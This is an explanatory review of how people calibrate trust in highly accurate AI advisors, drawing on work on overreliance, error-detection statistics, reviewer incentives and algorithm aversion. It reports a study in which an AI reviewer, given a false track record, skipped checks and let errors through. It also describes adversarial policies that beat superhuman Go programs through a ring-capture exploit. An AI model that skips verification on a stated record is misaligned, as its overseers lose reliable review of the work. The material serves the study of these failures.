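# How people calibrate trust in AI advisors that appear flawless or superhuman

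## Trust, reliance and the difference between rare errors and unseen errors

People have taken advice from machines for decades, including autopilots, warning systems and navigation software. Psychologists and engineers study whether people rely on a machine about as much as its performance deserves, a match they call calibration. The question has become harder since AI systems began to outperform most experts at some tasks. People learn when to doubt a mediocre advisor because they often see it fail, but they have much less to learn from when an advisor is better than they are and seldom makes a mistake they can see. They might stop checking its advice, grow suspicious, or find the machine eerie and turn away from it. They might also respond about as sensibly as their evidence allows.

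### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that an advisor will perform well, while reliance means following its advice or leaving it unchecked. Trust and reliance often don't match. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or explore what it can do, so a hurried user may copy an answer she half doubts. A pharmacist who fully trusts a dosing program may still check every dose because the hospital requires it. Researchers therefore can't use a questionnaire about trust in place of a record of what people did.

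*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) separates trust, which belongs to the user, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system and includes its competence and reliability. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how often the advisor is right. A user's reliance can match the advisor's accuracy on average without helping her avoid its errors. If an advisor is right 98 times in 100, and a user follows its advice 98 times in 100 but rejects two correct answers, she has followed both of the wrong ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) adopts from earlier work the condition that the system's trustworthiness must cause the user's trust. Someone who believes an accurate system because it writes in a confident tone does not meet this condition, and is right only by luck.

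Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in a 1997 typology that much later work builds on, treated misuse (relying too much) and disuse (relying too little) as opposite failures. John Lee and Katrina See made appropriate reliance the aim of design in a 2004 article on trust in automation. Misuse and disuse are now called overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is following wrong advice, or not checking it, when the person could have caught the error. Underreliance is rejecting or overriding advice that is right or better than the person's own judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute underreliance to people overestimating their own ability or distrusting a machine because of its past errors. If an advisor is right 98% of the time and a person rejects its answers at random, on average 49 of every 50 rejected answers will be correct.

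Many researchers leave the words "could have caught" out of that definition and count any adoption of a wrong output as overreliance. By this broader definition, everyone who regularly follows an imperfect advisor eventually overrelies, however sensibly they behave, and the rate of "overreliance" partly measures how hard the errors are to see. The narrower definition requires more evidence, because an experimenter has to show that the person had the knowledge, time and means to find the mistake.

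Human-factors researchers also divide the mistakes people make with machines into errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation. Lawyers made one when they filed a court brief citing six non-existent cases that a language model had generated. An error of omission is missing something important because the machine did not flag it. A radiologist makes one by looking closely only at the spots a program has marked and overlooking a tumour it left unmarked. Omissions are harder to notice because the user has no output to check, whereas a reader can look up a wrong citation.

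### What "flawless" can mean

An advisor may look flawless because it makes no errors, makes few errors, or makes errors that users rarely notice. The user's experience can be much the same in each case.

Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the user notices 4 of the 20. The true error rate is 2%. The visible error rate, the one the user meets, is 0.4%. The two are linked by a simple product:

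visible error rate = true error rate × share of errors that the user notices

If an advisor gets 2% of its answers wrong and the user notices 20% of those errors, she sees errors in 2% × 20% = 0.4% of its answers. She then has good reason to think its error rate is a fifth of what it is. Another advisor might make only 4 errors in 1,000 answers and have all of them noticed. Its visible record would be the same, so she could not tell from the record alone which advisor she had.

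When an advisor improves, the fall in visible errors can exaggerate how much better it has become. Suppose an older version is wrong 50 times in 1,000 and people notice half of its errors, while its successor, the advisor above, is wrong 20 times and people notice a fifth. Visible errors fall more than sixfold, from 25 to 4, but total errors fall only from 50 to 20, and unnoticed errors only from 25 to 16.

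The share of errors noticed depends on the user as well as on the machine. Of 20 errors, a specialist might notice 12 and a beginner none. Feedback from outside the advisor about the right answer, such as a biopsy result or whether a bridge stands, can reveal more errors later. Without feedback, long use does little to help users notice more of them. A user may also mistake a correct answer she doesn't understand for an error, so the error rate she perceives can exceed the true one.

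An experiment by Ventura and colleagues suggests that seeing an AI's outputs may not, by itself, teach people much about how well it performs. In the study, 418 people in the United Kingdom each viewed 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a program's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a second score for how dependable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its quality, with a bonus for accurate estimates. Their judgements did not get closer to the program's actual performance over the 15 cases. This may be largely because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants did not learn which outputs were errors. Participants also had trouble distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and accuracy in their ratings. The study covered only 15 cases per person, and because it recorded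 ratings, it provides evidence about trust but little about reliance.

### Better than people, and still wrong

The term "superhuman" adds further confusion, because it compares an advisor with people and sets no limit on its errors. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), a study of game-playing programs, distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play. Superhuman play is better than that of humans or strong practical opponents, while perfect play means choosing an optimal move in every legal position, as judged by an exact solver. A solver can check this in small games such as Connect Four, but most fields in which people want advice have no solver, and "superhuman" there means better than people on average.

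Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO is a recent example from medicine. Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. It was evaluated on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the physician or AI being evaluated starts with little information, asks questions and orders tests one step at a time, and names a diagnosis when ready. A separate language model holds the case file and releases findings on request.

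MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that they were not a team of specialists, which a hospital might use for a hard case. The simulation also did not measure patient outcomes. Within those limits, the system was more than twice as accurate as the physicians on the complex cases, but it was still wrong in about one in six, or some 50 of the 304.

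We can roughly estimate how many of those errors a doctor could have caught by assuming that the system and a physician with references succeed independently of each other. Both would then be right in about 30% of the complex cases, the system alone in 53%, the physician alone in 6%, and neither in 11%. When only one of them is right, it is the system about nine times in ten. A physician who backed her own opinion at every disagreement would lose far more correct diagnoses than she gained, while one who always deferred would lose the 6%. That 6% is probably an overestimate, since cases that defeat the system are likely to be hard for people too. A generalist working from her own diagnosis therefore probably couldn't correct most of the system's errors on such cases.

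Programs that beat leading professionals at Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, can still have a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents whose only purpose was to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when it searched ten million positions before each move. Amateurs could beat these same opponents. Their main method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise in time. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs consistently. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela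 Zero and FineArt among the programs with the same weakness. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled even ladders, a pattern that teachers show to beginners.

Repairing the ring weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

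- KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the trap to its training. The program then held off the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move.
- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a program that beat nearly everything it had met. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting.
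- A Go program built on a different type of neural network fell to the ring attack too.

The defences made attacks harder to find, and deeper search made some of them less effective. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. But Tseng and colleagues found that the new attacks were mostly variations on the old one. To a human player, they looked only slightly different and were no harder to defend against.

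These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary player who asks KataGo for advice will seldom see such a position. Its usual record of wins was accurate but contained very few rings. The case is useful for studying trust because an amateur could understand and avoid the errors once they were on the board. A superhuman advisor's mistakes may be too hard for its user to recognize, as many of the diagnostic ones probably are, or they may be plain to anyone who looks. Only mistakes the user could recognize can produce overreliance in the narrow sense.

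### Four predictions

Human factors research, which developed around cockpits, control rooms and factories, predicts overreliance. As visible failures become rare, people watch less closely and accept the occasional wrong answer. Watching a reliable machine too little to notice when it fails is called automation complacency.

The prediction that people will be suspicious of a flawless advisor comes from the psychology of judgement and decision making. The field's best-known finding about machines is algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice even when the machine performs at least as well. A flawless record might strengthen that preference if people think it is too good to be true.

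Research on robots and human likeness suggests another kind of rejection. The uncanny valley is a proposed drop in liking for things that are almost, but not quite, human. If it applies to ability as well as to faces and voices, a machine that reasons like a person but never makes mistakes could repel even people who fully accept that it is accurate.

Decision theory makes the remaining prediction, that people respond roughly as their information warrants. Ziyang Guo and colleagues published a framework of this kind in 2024. As Benk and Sokol describe it, the framework compares people's reliance with that of an ideal user who knows what each outcome is worth and revises beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Benk and Sokol object that it works only where the decision problem is already defined. They also argue that calibration requires someone who can tell which of the advisor's answers were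 correct, which nobody can do for many real decisions.

The decision-theoretic prediction is easy to confuse with the overreliance prediction, because under both, people follow some wrong advice. The user in the earlier example noticed only 4 of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers. If she checks as often as an error rate of 0.4% would justify, she checks too little given the true rate of 2%, but about the right amount given the errors she noticed. Evidence for overreliance has to show more than that, for instance that she accepts mistakes a quick look would have exposed. Suspicion would appear as people overriding correct answers more often as the clean record lengthens. Uncanny rejection would appear as people avoiding a machine they rate as accurate. Several of these can be true of one person, who may dislike an advisor, say so on a questionnaire, and follow it anyway.

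## What a spotless record proves and when checking is worth the cost

A user who has seen no errors in a long run of answers has some evidence that the advisor is reliable, but less than it may seem. She can use statistics to estimate how high the error rate could still be, then decide when to stop checking by comparing the effort of checking with the expected harm from missed errors. These calculations help in interpreting experiments, because a person who checks less after a clean run may be careless or may be responding reasonably to the evidence.

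### How much a clean run can prove

Suppose an advisor errs with probability p on each answer, independently of the others. The chance that n answers in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so the user can rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value she can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

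Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials in which no patient suffers an adverse event. After 300 clean answers, both formulas give an upper limit of about 1%.

That 1% is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the record. It shouldn't serve as a best guess, because the true rate may be much lower. An advisor that errs once in 1,000 answers would get through 300 without a mistake 74% of the time, so after a run of this length it would be hard to tell from a perfect one.

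The calculation also assumes that the user would have noticed every error. If she notices only a share d of them, the clean run limits only the visible error rate, p × d, and the limit on p becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

If d = 0.2, as it was for the user who noticed 4 of 20 errors, the true error rate could still be 5% after 300 clean answers. If she can't notice any errors, a clean record proves nothing, however long it gets. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. An AI user can't work out d from her own record, so researchers have to measure it, usually by planting errors.

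Engineers who certify safety-critical software add further conditions. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on such systems, failure-free hours count only if the software stayed exactly the same throughout, the conditions match the intended future use, and any failure would have been detected. For an AI advisor, an update to the underlying model or a new kind of question would restart the count. For example, 300 error-free answers about contracts put no upper limit on the error rate for tax questions.

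The value of d may itself fall as the advisor improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker whose ability to do the job unaided grows when she works through cases the AI gets wrong and fades when the AI does the work. A more reliable AI gives her fewer errors to learn from, so she must do a larger share of cases herself to maintain her skill. For radiologists, that share is above nine cases in ten in the model. This figure comes from a calibrated formula and depends on people learning mainly from the AI's errors. If checking correct answers built skill just as fast, the required share would not depend on the AI's error rate.

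### When a check pays for itself

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on what an error costs. Let L be the loss from an uncaught error, c the cost of one check, and d the share of errors that a deliberate check would catch. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an uncaught error costs $1,000, and a check takes $2 worth of the user's time and catches half of all errors. If the advisor is wrong 1% of the time, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $5, so checking is worth the cost. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check saves an average of 50 cents, which is less than it costs. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.4%.

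A user who follows this rule with the better advisor will occasionally accept a mistake that a check would have caught. These cases count as overreliance, but checking every answer would cost her four times what it saved. An experimenter who shows that people missed a catchable error has therefore not shown that they chose badly, unless the error was likely or serious enough to justify checking.

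Checking can also do harm, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose checking leads the user to replace one in 100 correct answers with a wrong one, and each wrong answer still loses her $1,000. If the advisor errs 1% of the time, she loses about $9.90 per answer from these replacements and gains $5 from the errors she catches, so she would do better not to check even if checking were free. This risk grows when the advisor is much more capable than the user, because most of their disagreements will then come from her mistakes.

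She can use the rule of three to work out how many clean answers she needs before she stops checking. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.4%, she needs 750 if her checks catch every error, and 1,500 if they catch half. Once she stops checking, she gains little further evidence. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they verify its decisions selectively and explore too little.

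### How checking should change as AI improves

A user can choose how long to check as well as whether to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time but with diminishing returns. If a draft contains an error, the time needed to find it averages κ minutes, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error found takes R minutes to repair, while one that slips through costs C minutes later on. A worker who knows the true error rate q should then check for

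V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(C − R)

and shouldn't check at all once q falls below q†. With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with it later, q† is about 0.85%.

If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, this worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each one, and errors will remain in 0.85% of them. If a better AI gets 2% wrong, she should spend about 4 minutes on each, and errors will still remain in 0.85%. The better AI saves her time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point she stops checking. A team whose final error rate stays flat after it gets a better AI may therefore be checking the right amount. The constant rate depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that it drifts under other curves.

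Overrating and underrating the AI both do harm, but overrating it does more. In this example, a worker who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. One who thinks the rate is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes. Qi and Wang reach a related result with a model in which workers divide limited effort among projects. Better AI raises joint output if workers judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort that output falls over some range as the AI improves. Underrating it only slows the gains.

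Lijo tested part of his model on AI reviewers, not people. One language model drafted short briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings, and another reviewed them. The reviewer could look up each figure. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and an uncaught error as 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

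When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews at 2%, and it checked every line in about half of reviews at 5% and in all of them at 10% and above. It seldom checked only some of the figures, as the model would recommend. Lijo then planted errors in 30% of the drafts and told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. An instruction to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the record was unverified and then checked nothing.

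Whenever the reviewer in this comparison looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected it, so all the damage came from not looking. But the experiment used only one reviewer model and stated the costs in its instructions, which are easier to follow than the costs of a real job are to estimate. The experiment shows that a false track record can be enough to make an AI reviewer stop checking, though people may respond differently.

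### Paying someone else to check

In many workplaces, the person who checks an AI's work doesn't bear the loss if an error gets through. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in a 2025 paper that these reviewers become harder to motivate as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose an employer can't see how carefully a reviewer works and pays her R for each answer that turns out to be correct. As before, a check costs her $2 of effort and catches half of the errors, so it raises her expected pay by p × 0.5 × R, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 1% she will check only if R exceeds $400, and at 0.1% only if it exceeds $4,000. The employer would owe her this amount for nearly every answer, since nearly all are correct, but a check saves him an average of only $5 at the higher error rate and 50 cents at the lower. It is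 therefore rational for him to refuse to pay that much and for her to approve whatever the AI produces.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that the problem also arises under other payment schemes. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate, even if the employer checks and pays for only a random sample of the answers. Schemes that tie pay to overall accuracy in a more complicated way may slow the increase. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the lower bound on expected payment then grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which rises by half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and still increases without limit as errors approach zero.

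These results rest on strong assumptions. The reviewer cares only about money and effort, knows the AI's error rate, and receives pay that depends on correct results and never falls below zero. Much of the result depends on that lower limit on pay. An employer who could fine her slightly over $400 for each error that got through could give her the same incentive while paying little more than the cost of her effort. Real reviewers may also fear losing a licence or take pride in careful work. An article on Bastani and Cachon's research in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, advises that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model leaves out such norms and so can't test that claim.

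Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If the employer plants errors in 2% of answers, a bonus slightly above $200 makes a $2 check worthwhile for her even if the AI never makes a mistake. She would collect the bonus on about one answer in 100, so the scheme costs the employer little more than $2 per answer, plus the expense of preparing the errors. It works only if she can't recognise a planted error without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, which look natural but may be scarce. In their simulations with survey data, the scheme and a better choice of which items to review together cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80%. The simulations assumed that reviewers work as hard as the theory predicts, so they don't show whether real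 reviewers would produce the same saving.

Other proposals change the work instead of the pay. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster and easier and training people to judge which tasks they can leave to the AI. Bastani and Cachon's research also supports using an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If an AI makes errors on 1% of its tasks, and all of them fall in a recognisable tenth of those tasks, the error rate there is 10%, and the pay needed to motivate a check in the earlier example drops from $400 to $40. An employer can also reward independent judgement directly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses which varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people also completed fewer tasks and sometimes relied less on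 an AI that was clearly better than they were.

### Why a firm might choose a weaker AI

A firm could also avoid the problem by choosing an AI that fails often enough to keep its workers alert. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models when this makes sense. A firm wants to pick the best of several projects, and an AI identifies that project with probability E. A worker can also put effort into studying the projects, but he would pick his own favourite, which may be worth less to the firm. If the AI has the final say, his effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so he works less as the AI improves.

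With the simplest cost of effort in the paper, the worker's chance of finding a good project is 1 − E. The firm's expected payoff, as a share of the best possible result, is then

E + (1 − E)² × α

where α is the value to the firm of the worker's favourite project relative to its own. Let α be 0.8. Without an AI, the firm gets 0.80. An AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time lowers this to 0.69, because the worker's lost effort outweighs the AI's contribution. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the firm is back where it started. At 90% the payoff is 0.91, and a perfect AI gives 1.

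In this example, the case for a weaker AI applies to mediocre systems and disappears as the AI approaches perfection. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm with a perfect AI should let it decide. The problem in Bastani and Cachon's contracting model instead gets worse near perfection. The results differ because the AIs fail in different ways. The AI in the 2020 model either finds the best project or recommends nothing, so everyone knows when the worker is needed. In the contracting model, a wrong answer looks like a right one, so someone has to check every answer to find the errors.

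For cases where workers still matter, the paper describes two designs that sacrifice some of the AI's quality to get more effort from them. An "unreliable AI" makes the final decision but performs below what is technically possible. An "antagonistic AI" leaves the decision to the worker but recommends options he dislikes, to give him a reason to find something better. In a hiring example from Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an unbiased program might provoke a biased manager into reading every application so that he can argue for candidates who resemble him. His extra effort would then work against the firm's aim of fairer hiring. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) discusses Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters, which examined whether workers really relax as an AI improves.

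### When perfection should raise suspicion

A longer clean record, which so far has always counted in the advisor's favour, can count against it when the record itself may be faulty. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses several cases in which accumulating unanimous evidence eventually weakens the conclusion it seems to support.

One example concerns a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first few positive results make British origin more likely, and after five the probability reaches about 95%. But an ordinary British pot should produce some negative results, so a longer run of positives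 makes contamination more likely. After 20 positives in a row, the probability of British origin is down to about 62%, and it falls towards 50% as the run continues.

The same reasoning applies to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from earlier experiments and assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. They relate this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant whom they unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

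An AI advisor's record can have a hidden fault of the same kind. A reviewer may approve everything without reading it, or a company may grade the advisor against an answer key that the advisor itself produced. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that her check is broken in this way and never shows an error. Otherwise the check works, and the advisor makes a visible error in 1% of answers. A working check would show 500 clean answers in a row with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.66%, while a broken one would always do so. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the check is broken is now

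0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0066) ≈ 61%

After 100 clean answers it would have been under 3%, and after 300 about 17%.

This example leaves out the possibility that the advisor really is flawless. Suppose the user gives that a 1% chance too, and lowers the chance of an ordinary advisor with a working check to 98%. After 500 clean answers, a broken check and a flawless advisor each have a probability of about 38%, and the ordinary advisor has 24%. After 1,000, the first two are at almost 50% each. More clean answers can never change the ratio between those two, because both produce a clean record with certainty. A user who began by thinking a flawless advisor ten times as likely as a broken check will still think so after a million clean answers.

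She can separate them by testing the check with planted errors. A working check that catches half of all errors will miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five misses would be strong evidence that it is broken. Her suspicion does not justify rejecting the advisor's answers, because a broken check makes the clean record worthless as evidence. She would return to whatever she believed about the advisor before, just as the odds on the Roman pot return to even. A broken check is a reason to think worse of the advisor only if someone had a motive to hide its errors.

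### When people take consistency for bias

People sometimes suspect an advisor merely for repeating the same recommendation. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied this in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, using a model and an experiment at Waseda University in Tokyo. A hidden pot holds five red and blue balls, three of one colour and two of the other, and a guesser has to name the majority colour. Each round, an advisor draws three balls, putting each one back, and recommends a colour. The advisor may be honest, or may earn money whenever the guesser picks one particular colour.

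An advisor who always recommends the same colour is more likely to be biased, while one who changes the recommendation shows that the evidence is close. A guesser who also draws balls of her own may therefore have good reason to reject either kind of advice. A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because even a probably biased advisor is right slightly more often than a coin toss.

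Of the 262 participants, those who received advice from a possibly biased person and had no information of their own followed it only about 75% of the time. Each repetition of the same advice lowered the odds that they would follow it by roughly 22%, and a change of advice lowered the odds too. When participants knew that the human advisor was honest, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice. Participants who had seen more changes of advice also rated their advisor as more likely to be unbiased. Their suspicion of repetitive advisors thus had some basis, but acting on it made them worse off, so it can be reasonable to trust an advisor less and still follow the advice as often as before.

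Guessers reacted less to repetition when the advisor was a computer program. Among possibly biased programs, each repetition lowered the odds of following the advice by about 6%, which could be due to chance. Across all conditions, people followed programs about 6 percentage points more often than human advisors, but this result was also statistically weak. Kamijo and colleagues attribute the difference to programs having no hidden motives. But guessers knew the programs' exact rules, including a 10% chance of error, and knew nothing comparable about the human advisors. Some of the programs were also deliberately biased, and the games with them ran for 20 rounds instead of 10. The known rules may have reassured people more than the absence of a human. Nobody learned the right colour until the game ended, so guessers had no record of correct answers to judge. The experiment therefore tested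 reactions to repeated and changing advice rather than to a spotless record.

Under the models in this section, a user who has seen 500 clean answers should relax if she is confident in her check and test it if she doubts it. Which applies depends on how likely she thinks it is that the check is broken and how many errors she believes she would notice. Theory has to take these beliefs as given, and can't establish whether people hold them in any stable form or act on them. None of these models includes a dislike of the machine itself, so under them a person who turned down advice she knew to be excellent would be making a mistake.

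## Experiments on choosing between human and machine advice

Psychologists have tested how people respond to machine advisors mainly by comparing machine advice with human advice, and their findings seem to conflict. In some experiments, people reject an algorithm that forecasts better than they do (algorithm aversion). In others, they give advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation). The experiments also used different tasks, and only some let people see the algorithm make mistakes.

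### Two ways to measure reliance

In one design, participants choose whether an algorithm's forecasts or a person's will determine their cash bonus. The person may be the participant or someone else. Participants usually have to rely entirely on one or the other, and they choose before seeing the forecasts that determine the bonus.

In the other design, a participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers measure how far she moved towards the advice:

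weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 200 pounds, reads advice of 160 pounds and settles on 170, she has moved 30 of the 40 pounds between her guess and the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. Group averages can be misleading, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the group ignored it and the other half copied it.

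The same person can appear averse to algorithms in one design and appreciative of them in the other. Someone who gives advice from algorithms a weight of 0.4 and advice from people a weight of 0.3 shows algorithm appreciation. But she still trusts her own estimate more than either, so if she had to bet on her own estimate or the algorithm's, she might well choose her own.

Neither measure shows by itself whether a person relies on the advice as much as she should. If her errors and the advisor's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate blend of the two estimates gives the advice a weight of

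s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of her errors and a the typical size of the advisor's. Two equally good judges should meet halfway. If her errors are three times as large as the advisor's, the best weight is 9/10, and for a flawless advisor it is 1. A person can therefore favour algorithms over people and still rely on them too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research in which people made less use of good advice than they could have.

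### After people see an algorithm err

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that reported five betting studies. In three, participants played a business school's admissions officer. They read past applicants' files and forecast how each had ranked among classmates, on a percentile scale that combined grades, classmates' respect and career success. In the other two, participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

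Participants first went through one of four conditions. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made forecasts and saw their own results, some did both, and a control group did neither. This practice round covered 15 students or 10 states. Everyone then chose whether the model or a human would determine their bonus. The human was the participants themselves in four studies and an earlier participant in Study 4. Study 2 used only the condition in which participants saw both forecasters, to test whether different bonus rules changed the result.

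| Study | Task | Participants | Average error of model and human | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | 361 | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | about 40 points |
| 2 | Students | 206 | 22.6 and 29.1 percentiles | no comparison group |
| 3a | States | 410 | 4.3 and 8.5 ranks | about 13 points |
| 3b | States | 1,036 | 4.4 and 8.3 ranks | about 15 points |
| 4 | Students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | about 24 points |

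The last column compares people who saw both forecasters perform with people who never saw the model perform. Its figures are estimates from the published test statistics, assuming bets were split roughly evenly overall.

In all four studies with a comparison group, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human, even though the human made larger errors. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only that 83%, seeing the model perform still reduced bets on it, although in Study 3a the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

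Participants in Study 1 overestimated both the model's accuracy and their own. People who had seen neither the model's results nor their own thought that 47% of the model's forecasts would land within 5 percentiles of the correct answer, but the bonuses imply that about 18% did. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, which was lower but more accurate. Those who had seen both guessed 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, when their own true figure was about 14%. Although this last group rated the model slightly higher than themselves on average, most of them bet on their own forecasts.

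Confidence followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, people in the control group of Study 1 rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 and in themselves at 2.7. Among those who saw both perform, the ratings were 2.6 for the model and 2.7 for themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Equal confidence didn't seem to give them enough reason to hand the decision over to the model.

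Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a person's past errors would be less predictive of her future ones, and it would make sense to forgive them. But participants received no feedback during the paid forecasts, so they had little chance to learn.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested what happens when people expect a lot of an algorithm and then see it fall short. The algorithm was clearly not flawless, since its forecasts of student success missed by 23 percentiles on average. The researchers expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm whose errors go unseen or whose predictions are nearly perfect, and they cite the praise for Nate Silver's election model after it called all 50 states correctly in 2012. They did not test this prediction, and they left open how large an algorithm's advantage must be before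 people keep using it after an error. In their studies, the model's errors were at best about half the size of the human's.

### The appeal of a nearly perfect answer

Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti offered one explanation in 2020, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before, so a forecast that misses by 20 feels less than twice as bad as one that misses by 10. Such people will favour a forecaster who is sometimes almost exactly right, even if that forecaster does worse on average.

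Suppose the unpleasantness of an error equals the square root of its size. An algorithm always misses by 10, so its average unpleasantness is √10, or about 3.2. A human expert is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 the other half. Her average error is larger, at 12, but her average unpleasantness is half of √24, or about 2.4, so people will choose her. They will switch to the algorithm only when its error falls below 6, half of her average.

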